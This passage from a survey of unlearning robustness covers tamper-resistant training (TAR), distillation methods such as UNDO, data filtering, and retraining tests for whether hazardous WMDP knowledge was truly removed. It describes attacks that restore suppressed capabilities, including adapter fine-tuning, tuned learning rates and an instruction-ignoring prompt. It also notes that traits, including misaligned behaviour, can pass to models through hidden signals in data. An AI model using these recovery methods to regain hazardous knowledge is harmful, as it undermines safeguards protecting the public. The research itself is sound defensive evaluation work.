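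Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the first few steps of fine-tuning. The TAR model's gradients are extremely large in those steps, so an attacker who starts at the full learning rate changes the weights too much and breaks the model. With a lower starting rate, the training loss falls smoothly to zero. They suspect that TAR depends on this instability. If they are right, fine-tuning failed because it damaged the model before it could recover the knowledge, not because the knowledge was missing.

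Some of Tamirisa and colleagues' own results fit this account. When TAR kept accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on harmless subjects was also low. When they left out the initial random mapping, the model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 47.3% before the attacks to 35.5% after them, even though the attacks fine-tuned it mostly on biology text.

All six simulated attackers for biosecurity used the same optimizer, changed all the weights and started at the full learning rate. None used adapters, and fine-tuning with adapters largely broke TAR in both groups' tests. The objective only rewards resistance to attacks in the set A, and changing the optimizer, schedule, data or trainable weights may produce an attack outside it.

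TAR can generalise a little beyond the attacks used in training. In an early version, an attack that combined harmless and hazardous text raised accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to the training, a 500-step attack that used the two kinds of text in the opposite order reached only 29.7%. Training against longer simulated attacks also protected the model for more steps. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But developers have to anticipate attacks before they release the weights, and missing one is enough to leave the model vulnerable.

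Averages can hide such an attack. If 24 attacks each leave accuracy at 30% and two adapter attacks each raise it to 65%, the average is below 33%, even though anyone who uses an adapter recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case or making narrower claims. They compare narrower claims to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes, some of which are certified only to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

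### Evidence that the knowledge remained

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned TAR on its own retain set, passages whose content the model was meant to keep, and largely recovered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. These passages should not have taught it the answers. A language model had sorted them, so a few relevant ones may have slipped in, but they are unlikely to explain such a large recovery. The result is hard to reconcile with the knowledge having been removed. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on economics texts barely changed hazardous accuracy, from 28.1% to 30.1%, but they used a learning rate ten times lower than Qi and colleagues did.

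RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on either of two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set taught the model to take on an obedient persona, which could itself weaken refusals, but the other contained ordinary instructions and answers. The test measured compliance, so it shows that the behaviour came back but is weaker evidence that particular facts had survived.

Qi and colleagues recovered knowledge from the first TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored 24% on the biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the questions in Llama's conversation format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the retain set had contained a good deal of forget-set material. After they removed it and retrained, the new model stayed near chance in both formats.

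### The loss of fluency

This came with damage to the corrected model's ability to write. The table compares both TAR models with the original Llama in Qi and colleagues' tests. Higher scores are better in all rows but the last two. The perplexity scores come from GPT-2, a separate small model, and are high for garbled text.

| Test | Original | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
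| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The only loss in Tamirisa and colleagues' main results was a drop of about ten points on MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. When it had to write out an answer, it often wrote nonsense, even for questions such as "What is microbiology?" Both models also complied with more harmful requests than the original did, perhaps because the training had weakened the refusals learned earlier.

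The damage also means that customers who fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes start from a much weaker one. Tamirisa and colleagues add that these customers would have to keep forget-set material out of their data or risk ruining the result.

### Tests since 2025

Developers now have more systematic ways to test such defences, but results remain hard to compare. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) listed earlier studies by the largest number of fine-tuning steps each had tried against its safeguards. It warns that the comparison is rough because the studies used different models, data and batch sizes, and that the step counts cover the whole run, not just the steps an attack needed to succeed. Its own models, trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material, resisted more fine-tuning than the earlier studies had tested.

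In *TamperBench*, Hossain (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The benchmark searches for the most effective attack settings for each model, which addresses the main weakness that Qi and colleagues had found in earlier tests. Defences added during safety training largely failed against the resulting attacks. Fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts was usually the most damaging attack. A few months later, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported the finding in its title.

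Resistance to fine-tuning may be the wrong target. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or activations at much lower cost than retraining it. The paper tests three models against such attacks, including a small Llama model with a defence meant to make it self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. That defence, like TAR's, takes effect only when someone changes the weights.

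## Distilling an unlearned model into new weights

Every method so far adjusts the weights that learned the unwanted knowledge. Distillation can avoid this. It trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, and AI companies already use it to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. If the teacher no longer shows the unwanted knowledge and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn only from the teacher's behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (June 2025). Their results are the best evidence that a developer can turn a model that has some knowledge into one that lacks it, though the clearest results come from very small models.

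### The oracle-matching experiment

Lee and colleagues first tested distillation under ideal conditions, with a teacher that had never been trained on the knowledge to be forgotten. They trained one model with 100 million weights on equal parts English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. They trained both students on English and Korean text to match the oracle's next-token probabilities, until the students' KL divergence from the oracle was close to zero. In a second version, with 300 million weights, the original model learned all four arithmetic operations and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

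Lee and colleagues then ran a 500-step relearning attack on about eight million tokens of Korean or two million tokens of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and counted the attacker's best result at each point. The student that had started from the original weights relearned quickly, while the one that had started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

The two students had the same teacher and training text and gave almost the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so the faster one must have kept something from those weights that its outputs did not show. A toy model with two numbers illustrates how this can happen. Its output is g × k, where k is the strength of a stored fact and g is a gate that lets it through, and the output should be 1 when the model gives the fact. If g = 0, a model with k = 1 and a model with k = 0.01 both output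 0, so no question can tell them apart. One training step on the error ½(1 − gk)² at a learning rate of 0.5 moves the gate by 0.5 × k, which raises the first model's output to 0.5 and the second's to only 0.00005.

Most of the losses in earlier sections train the model toward a proxy target, such as a low probability, a refusal or a random vector. Here the target was the exact outputs of a model that never learned Korean, yet the student that started from the original weights still kept the knowledge. A better forget loss is therefore unlikely to be enough if training starts from the original weights and stops once the outputs look right. The result also casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which reward a close match with a reference model.

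Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, went further in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that training builds weights that serve many predictions at once, rather than storing capabilities in separate parts of a network. Removing one capability therefore means rebuilding much of that shared structure, and he expects the compute required to grow with how much has to change. He suspects that no method using little compute will ever remove knowledge robustly from a dense network. This conjecture rests on a few tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with how selective some newer methods are. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, weakened a relearning attack of fixed length by steering the change into minor directions.

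### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who had an oracle could release it instead of distilling it, so in practice the teacher has to be the original model after ordinary unlearning. Unlearn-and-Distill first suppresses the knowledge with an existing method, then trains a randomly initialised student to match the suppressed model's outputs on the original training text.

Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean, or multiplication and division, with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (maximum entropy), which makes the model as uncertain as possible about forget text. MaxEnt raised the prediction loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45, so distillation could transfer almost nothing about Korean from this model's outputs. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The models were weak to begin with, since a loss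 of 4.94 means that the correct next English token typically got a probability of about 0.7%.

The students then trained for as many steps as the original models had. All of them resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some did nearly as well as models that had never seen the forget data. In arithmetic, RMU separated the operations badly. Every setting that pushed accuracy on multiplication and division below 10% also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 61.5% or less. The student of that RMU teacher relearned quickly and was the weakest of all the students. Lee and colleagues attribute this to poor suppression, because a teacher that gives no correct answers may still reveal the knowledge in how it distributes probability among the wrong ones.

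The post announcing *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an earlier leak of this kind. A small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, had unlearned the ability to tell stories involving trees, but its student was still vulnerable to relearning. Fabien Roger, who also works on unlearning, asked in the comments whether the procedure was any different from filtering the training data. On his account, an RMU model produces noise when text looks harmful and otherwise behaves like the original, so distilling it uses RMU as a rough filter. A developer could instead train a proper classifier on the same small labelled sample and skip the harmful passages.

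The reply was that a student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal a secret even on harmless text. Suppose a company has one data centre in a secret location and another in a public one. Filtering deletes every sentence about the secret data centre. But when the student reaches a sentence about the public one, a teacher that knows both will put high probability on both locations, and the student learns the secret. In a preliminary TinyStories experiment, the student could still do the forbidden task after the forget text was deleted from the distillation data. The same filter worked in the Korean experiment, where forget and retain text look nothing alike. Roger doubted that RMU would fix such leaks either, since it presumably changes predictions on harmless-looking text very little. Neither side had run the experiment that would settle this.

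### Noising the old weights

Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of computation. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) tries to save some of it by reusing part of the old model. The developer

1. suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt;
2. damages every weight of the suppressed model;
3. distils the undamaged suppressed model into the damaged copy, until the copy recovers 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone once through the training data.

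The damage in the second step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α sets how much of the old weight goes, and β sets the size of the noise that replaces it. Take a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.25 and β = 0 it becomes 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 it becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. At α = 1 nothing of the old weight remains, and the method is the same as Unlearn-and-Distill.

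When β is zero, the second step adds no noise. It shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so multiplying all the weights by 4/3 would exactly reverse a 25% shrinkage. The damage therefore removes no information by itself. Any removal has to happen during distillation, as the model rebuilds its skills from a worse starting point, and the model could partly regrow the old structure. In his essay, Lee similarly calls sufficient damage necessary but not sufficient for robust unlearning.

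To score the method, Lee and colleagues compared it with two others after the same relearning attack:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}{P_{\text{data filtering}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}$$

Here P is performance on the forget task. A score of 0 means that UNDO resisted the attack no better than plain suppression, and 1 means that it resisted it as well as a model trained from scratch without the forget data. Suppose that after the attack the suppressed model gets 80% of multiplications and divisions right, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 65%. The score is (65 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 0.5. Even a model with a perfect score can learn a good deal from the attack. In the arithmetic task, the filtered model actually reached about 50% after 500 steps.

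Robustness rose with α, and so did the computation needed to repair the model. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. The size of the noise mattered much less than α. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered training with 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

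Roger called it "brutally expensive" to use about 30% of the computation of training from scratch for a robustness score of only 50%. He had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. Lee and colleagues replied that no earlier method had offered this kind of trade-off, and that large companies probably distil more efficiently than they did. They were also surprised that distillation took about as much computation as the original training in their experiments. They guessed that they had trained the original models too little, or that a different setting of the distillation loss would have sped it up.

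Lee and colleagues compared UNDO, with α at 0.6, against GradDiff, MaxEnt, SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL, an earlier method that distils without damaging the weights first. None did as well as UNDO at the same budgets. Several initially balanced forgetting and utility well but had lost much of that balance after 40 steps of relearning. After 500 steps, SAM and RepNoise had also deteriorated badly, while UNDO stayed closest to the filtered model. Lee and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, on small models they had trained, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a dedicated attack on UNDO.

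### UNDO on WMDP

Lee and colleagues' most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights, and WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0) and distilled. They then attacked each model in seven ways, varying the text, the length of the passages and the learning rate, and kept the strongest attack against each method. UNDO made the suppression from both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse in every comparison. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and utility. UNDO was among the best methods on biology but only competitive on cybersecurity.

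The result is probably weaker because the distillation used too little computation. In the small models, α = 0.6 worked well and required distillation on about 35% of the original training text for Korean, or 20% for arithmetic. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens, and 35% of that would be 700 billion. Lee and colleagues distilled on 300 million, or 0.015%, in runs of about seven hours on one processor. The MMLU scores after distillation show that this was too little to repair heavier damage.

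| Share of each weight taken away (α) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the model's answers were no better than guesses, so the setting that had beaten other methods on Korean and arithmetic was not properly tested on hazardous knowledge. A company with the full training corpus could run that test and might find that distillation works as well at scale as in a 100-million-weight model, but that remains an extrapolation. All the attacks were relearning attacks, and Lee and colleagues concede that UNDO may be vulnerable to other ways of extracting knowledge.

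Some newer methods also use distillation but train the model's existing weights instead of new ones, which takes much less compute. *DUET* (2026) uses the original model as the teacher, with a prompt that makes it refuse questions on the forget topic, and trains the refusals into the model's own weights. On 500 Harry Potter questions, a further prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions badly weakened the prompted teacher's forgetting, but DUET's scores on the forget topic stayed low. This would be expected, since DUET no longer contains a prompt for the user to cancel, so the result shows little about what knowledge remains in the weights.

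*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) tries to estimate the oracle. It shrinks the model's weights, retrains them briefly on the retain set, and uses the resulting change in predictions to estimate the direction towards a model that never saw the forget data. In later rounds it extrapolates further in that direction. It then distils this estimate into the existing model, with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text. The loss is lowest when the model matches the estimate, so extra training brings the model closer to it, whereas gradient ascent would push the model past it. But Lee and colleagues' student models matched a real oracle, and the one built on the old weights still relearned quickly, so a better estimate of the oracle's outputs does not prevent relearning.

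### Can a student inherit what its teacher hides?

The case for distilling into new weights assumes that a teacher's outputs cannot transmit its hidden knowledge. Research on a different problem gives some reason to doubt this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences acquired the same preference. Misaligned behaviour also spread through data that looked harmless. The peer-reviewed version is titled *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

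At first this seemed to support distillation into random weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The theoretical explanation was that if two models start from the same weights, a training step on one model's outputs moves the other towards it, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights would then learn only what the teacher's outputs show. Lee cited this in his essay as a complementary explanation of his team's results.

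That explanation now looks less secure. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the order and source of the training data, and model size and architecture, and found that traits could pass from teacher to student when any of these differed. Those experiments used base models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and Lee and colleagues also distilled at that stage.

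Capabilities can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a 35-billion-weight teacher learned a numerical task from 50,000 examples. The student then trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its replies to ordinary instructions, after a filter had removed every text containing a digit. The student learned some of the task when it trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token, but not when it trained on the words alone. UNDO and Unlearn-and-Distill also train on full probabilities.

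These findings do not make a case against distillation, because in all of them the teacher displayed the trait or skill in its own behaviour, whereas a suppressed teacher does not display the forgotten knowledge. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces subliminal learning mainly to a single direction in the teacher's activations, which the student learns to reproduce. Removing that direction while the teacher generates its data largely prevents the transfer, so knowledge that a teacher never activates while producing its outputs should leave a much weaker trace in them, or none. The relearning attacks are more direct evidence. The students with random weights relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen it, and they should have been faster if much had come through the teacher's probabilities.

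At low α, UNDO is more vulnerable than Unlearn-and-Distill to hidden traits passing from teacher to student. Its student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a starting point. Nobody seems to have measured whether forgotten knowledge returns this way.

### Training on filtered data instead

Lee and colleagues treat data filtering as the gold standard, and other work shows why. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained without text on dual-use biology, resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, with no loss of general ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much fine-tuning each model needed to match one trained on all the data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the flagged documents needed 1.5 times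 as many tokens as the RMU model, and a model trained with only the flagged tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The gap widened as models grew.

A model trained on filtered data can still learn about the removed subject from the remaining text. In the comments on UNDO, Roger suggested using unlearning losses during the original training, by reversing the ordinary loss on harmful passages as they come up. Another commenter recalled a finding that this damaged general ability, but had no reference. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried it with medicine as the subject to forget and found little damage. They removed the fifth of the corpus most related to medicine and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on a sample of the removed text. They then measured how many million tokens of PubMed, a database of medical papers, an attacker needed to train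 on to match the PubMed loss of a model trained on the full corpus.

| Weights (millions) | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU on the filtered model | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and it raised the loss on general text by only 0.01 compared with a model trained on everything. The loss rose more on biology, the closest subject that the model was meant to keep. Adding RMU to an already filtered model helped very little at any size.

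The absolute token counts are small, however. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER at one billion weights were about 0.01% of the original training. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million. The two tests are very different, though. Glarou and Jaggi measured whether a small model could predict medical papers about as well as another small model, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well models answered questions on biological threats. Some of the early gain on PubMed probably comes from learning how medical papers are written. When Glarou and Jaggi ran the attack for longer and scored medical questions instead, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering but only matched token filtering by the end.

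Every version of filtering requires someone to choose the unwanted subject before training starts. With distillation, developers can choose later, once people have seen what the model can do. Lee and colleagues stress this advantage and describe their method as a way to respond to problems, whereas filtering tries to prevent them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a small set of weights during training, so that a developer can delete those weights afterwards. On a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did. The developer can decide after training whether to keep the full model, but still has to choose the subject beforehand.

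## Retraining on some forgotten facts to recover others

A relearning attack may teach the model a subject again instead of recovering suppressed knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. A test by Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (October 2024), avoids most of this problem. They made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, fine-tuned it on some of them, and then asked it about the others.

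### A definition of removal

Their definition asks what the weights would look like if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had dated from 1949 and the training text had said so. If a method removes the date, the weights it produces should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. They may still differ by chance, because training is partly random. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

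$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

A successful attack sets a minimum on this quantity. If two years are equally likely, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. If an attacker who has the unlearned weights names the right year 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits, so the weights must still contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

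The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no method could remove that inference without removing much general knowledge.

### The test

Nobody can measure this mutual information directly, since that would require training many models on different versions of history. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts and split it at random into two parts, T and V. The developer makes the model unlearn both. The attacker gets T, and V serves only to score the result. A good method is then one that minimises

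$$\max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

that is, the accuracy on V after the strongest attack that uses T. The attack they try is simply fine-tuning on T, which they call retraining on T (RTT). If a method has taught the model a general habit of withholding facts, breaking the habit on T should break it on V too. Because T says nothing about V, an attacker can train on hundreds of questions without teaching the model the answers.

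The experiments used Llama 3 8B and four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five of ten loosely related categories | Original training | The other five categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Original training | Educational web pages |
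| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning before unlearning | Some MMLU categories |

Many WMDP questions overlap. For example, two are about the same file in the software of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger therefore removed near-duplicates, along with questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions. They say that most of the questions they removed were probably fine to keep.

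In each dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They tested GradDiff, RMU, and fine-tuning on random wrong answers, with one sentence asserting each incorrect option. Unlearning used plain sentences written by GPT-4o, while retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by making the model worse at one format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value.

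The attacker made six passes over T at each of six learning rates, and Deeb and Roger reported the best result, averaged over two choices of V. Picking the best run by its score on V inflates the figure a little. A control in which they retrained a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays gives an idea of how much. Its accuracy on V peaked at 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, so T had taught it almost nothing about V. The same check isn't possible with this model on the other datasets, because it already knows those facts, so the independence of T and V there depends on how Deeb and Roger built the datasets.

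### What came back

GradDiff and RMU lowered accuracy on V substantially, and random wrong answers lowered it less. On all three datasets of knowledge from the original training, retraining on T brought accuracy back close to where it had started, whichever method they had used. They summarise this with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

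Retraining on some of the forgotten facts recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy on the others in every case. The attack also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released.

The 5% limit might have kept the methods from unlearning hard enough, so Deeb and Roger raised it to 10%, 30% and 100%. Even when they ran RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining recovered many of the dates. Dropping the retain loss often made no difference either.

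The recovery rate differs from the recovered share, which counts only the accuracy that unlearning took away. Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B in 2026, and their figures for the Years dataset show how much the two measures can differ. Their table calculates the recovery rate by dividing by the original model's score of 68.4%, which was measured without retraining that model. They combined CIR with the removal of dominant components to steer unlearning into minor directions.

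| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Recovery rate | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 94% | 88% |
| Perpendicular MLP outputs | 27.0 | 51.5 | 75% | 59% |
| RMU with both techniques | 31.7 | 33.7 | 49% | 5% |
| Perpendicular MLP outputs with both techniques | 25.9 | 30.9 | 45% | 12% |
| A model that only guesses | 25.0 | 25.0 | 37% | 0% |

On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing has a recovery rate of 37%, because guessing gets a quarter of them right. This floor is higher when the original model scored lower, and it is 43% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original scored 57.6%. A rate of 88% therefore overstates the surviving knowledge somewhat. On the Years dataset, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

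The last two methods also rank differently under the two measures. The method that ends with the lower accuracy does better on recovery rate, while the RMU version, which scored higher before the attack, does better on recovered share. The choice of measure matters more for random wrong answers, because a high recovery rate there partly reflects knowledge the method never hid.

### Why some facts bring back others

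Two groups have since proposed explanations. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unlearning adds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set would remove the inhibitor, so the rest would come back too. They reproduced the effect in a toy 145-weight classifier trained to stop recognising two groups of points on a plane. Retraining it on one group raised its accuracy on the other from 2% to 93%.

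Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute this recovery to the damage unlearning does to general concepts. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact or because its representation of "capital" has been damaged. On a small Llama model, they estimated that unlearning the French capital also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The text an attacker retrains on contains the same general concepts, so retraining repairs them and restores the facts that depend on them.

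In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang recorded the model's WMDP accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. A later attack never raised accuracy above that level, so the unlearning done before the damage began survived, and usually only the later part was reversible. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that stronger unlearning didn't help, since it mostly adds damage. Sondej and Yang also attribute the earlier failures to the 5% allowance, which they describe as a limit on retain loss, although Deeb and Roger had set it on accuracy.

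Their own technique, CIR, avoids this damage by limiting each update to what is specific to the fact. Using the same split into T and V, Sondej and Yang reported that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best rival method did on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These multiples are large partly because the rivals had little effect. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so an 80-fold advantage means the best rival lowered it by less than one point. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported clearer results with methods that build on CIR. Their best method left accuracy on WMDP biology at 26.4% after retraining, compared with 64.0% for the original model, and barely affected general ability. So the 88% finding describes the methods of 2024, and at least one line of work has since come close to chance on the same test.

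### Facts learned by fine-tuning

The Random Birthdays dataset gave a different result after a correction. In the first version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them. The recovery rate was then below 35% for GradDiff and random wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU.

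A rate below 35% is close to what a model would get without knowing the birthdays. If the model knew the birthdays about as well as in a companion experiment, where it answered 98% correctly, it answered at most about 34% correctly after the attack. The model that had never seen the birthdays got 31.2%.

In principle, the attack could have failed because the birthdays were too well hidden. Deeb and Roger tested this by hiding some on purpose. They taught the model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied GradDiff to the second half. The stored facts could not change, so any that disappeared were only suppressed. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to withhold particular facts rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and 82% on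 the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%, about the same as on the retain set. The attack can therefore recover hidden birthdays, though Deeb and Roger caution that this kind of hiding may not resemble what happens in practice.

Their guess is that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found something similar in models that handle both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people and landmarks, then compared how the models forgot these with how they forgot real faces and landmarks. Under NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the invented items collapsed within the first epoch, while knowledge of the real ones decayed much more slowly. The experiment measured how quickly the answers disappeared, not whether an attack could bring them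 back, so it supports only the first half of the explanation.

They also offer a proof. For knowledge added by fine-tuning, the weights from before the fine-tuning are a perfect solution that costs nothing. For knowledge from the original training, they show that, under certain assumptions, lowering the score on the target by γ costs at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

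on other knowledge. Here μ, K and ε₀ are constants that describe the model. The formula has the form one would expect if K limited how fast the target score can change as the weights move. The weights would then have to move at least γ/K, and the loss on everything else would grow roughly with the square of that distance. With K = 2, μ = 5 and ε₀ = 0.1, lowering the target by 0.4 costs at least 0.08, and lowering it by 0.8 costs at least 0.36. The bound is only as good as its assumptions, and the free solution for fine-tuned knowledge is one that an unlearning method may not find.

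Unlike the facts in the other datasets, the birthdays are invented and the model learned them late. Invented facts may be easier to remove because nothing else in the model depends on them. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need invented facts that a model learned during its original training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides models trained on text with made-up biographies inserted, and proposes them as a testbed for unlearning.

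Success on benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may not carry over to what a model learned in its original training, though failure on them still counts against a method. *PULSE* (2025) therefore tests unlearning of celebrities the model already knew separately from unlearning of facts added by fine-tuning. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models that Chew and colleagues list use only facts added by fine-tuning. Knowledge added by fine-tuning is not always easy to remove, either. Models for the MUSE benchmark learned their books and news articles that way, and rounding the weights to 4 bits after unlearning brought much of that text back.

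### When the attack recovers nothing

Deeb and Roger say that a failed recovery does not prove the method removed the facts. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on T would recover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden in the weights.

Qian and colleagues built something close to this, called layered unlearning, which divides the forget set into parts A, B and C. It unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The model should end up with several inhibitors that cover different parts. They tested the method on Zephyr with RMU and WMDP, allowing retain accuracy to fall by up to 10%. After retraining on multiple-choice questions from C, the model unlearned with ordinary RMU scored 43% on A, while the layered one scored 26%, which is about chance.

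When Qian and colleagues retrained the layered model on plain text about C instead of questions, its accuracy on A rose to 36%. Text about C should not teach A, so some knowledge of A had probably survived despite the earlier score of 26%. The layered model was also protected mostly in one direction, since an attacker who started with A recovered B about as well as from ordinary RMU. The near-chance scores of Xiao and colleagues may not show that the knowledge was gone either, because they attacked mainly by retraining on T and left jailbreaks and quantization for future work.

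Training settings also matter. Deeb and Roger ran their test on a RepNoise model and searched more learning rates and training lengths than usual. The attack then reached the same accuracy as fine-tuning the undefended model. With a narrower search, RepNoise might have appeared to remove the knowledge. The test therefore takes a lot of compute, because each new method needs its own search.

The test also doesn't work for skills. If the aim is to remove a model's ability to write code, practicing on half of the exercises would help with the other half even in a model that had never programmed, so no split gives an uninformative T. Facts can have a milder version of this problem. Sondej and Yang found that on the cybersecurity questions where their attack had raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Retraining may have taught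 the model to guess better on these questions. If so, part of the recovered accuracy reflects test-taking, and a model without the knowledge would score above 25% after the same retraining.

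## Privacy and copyright benchmarks

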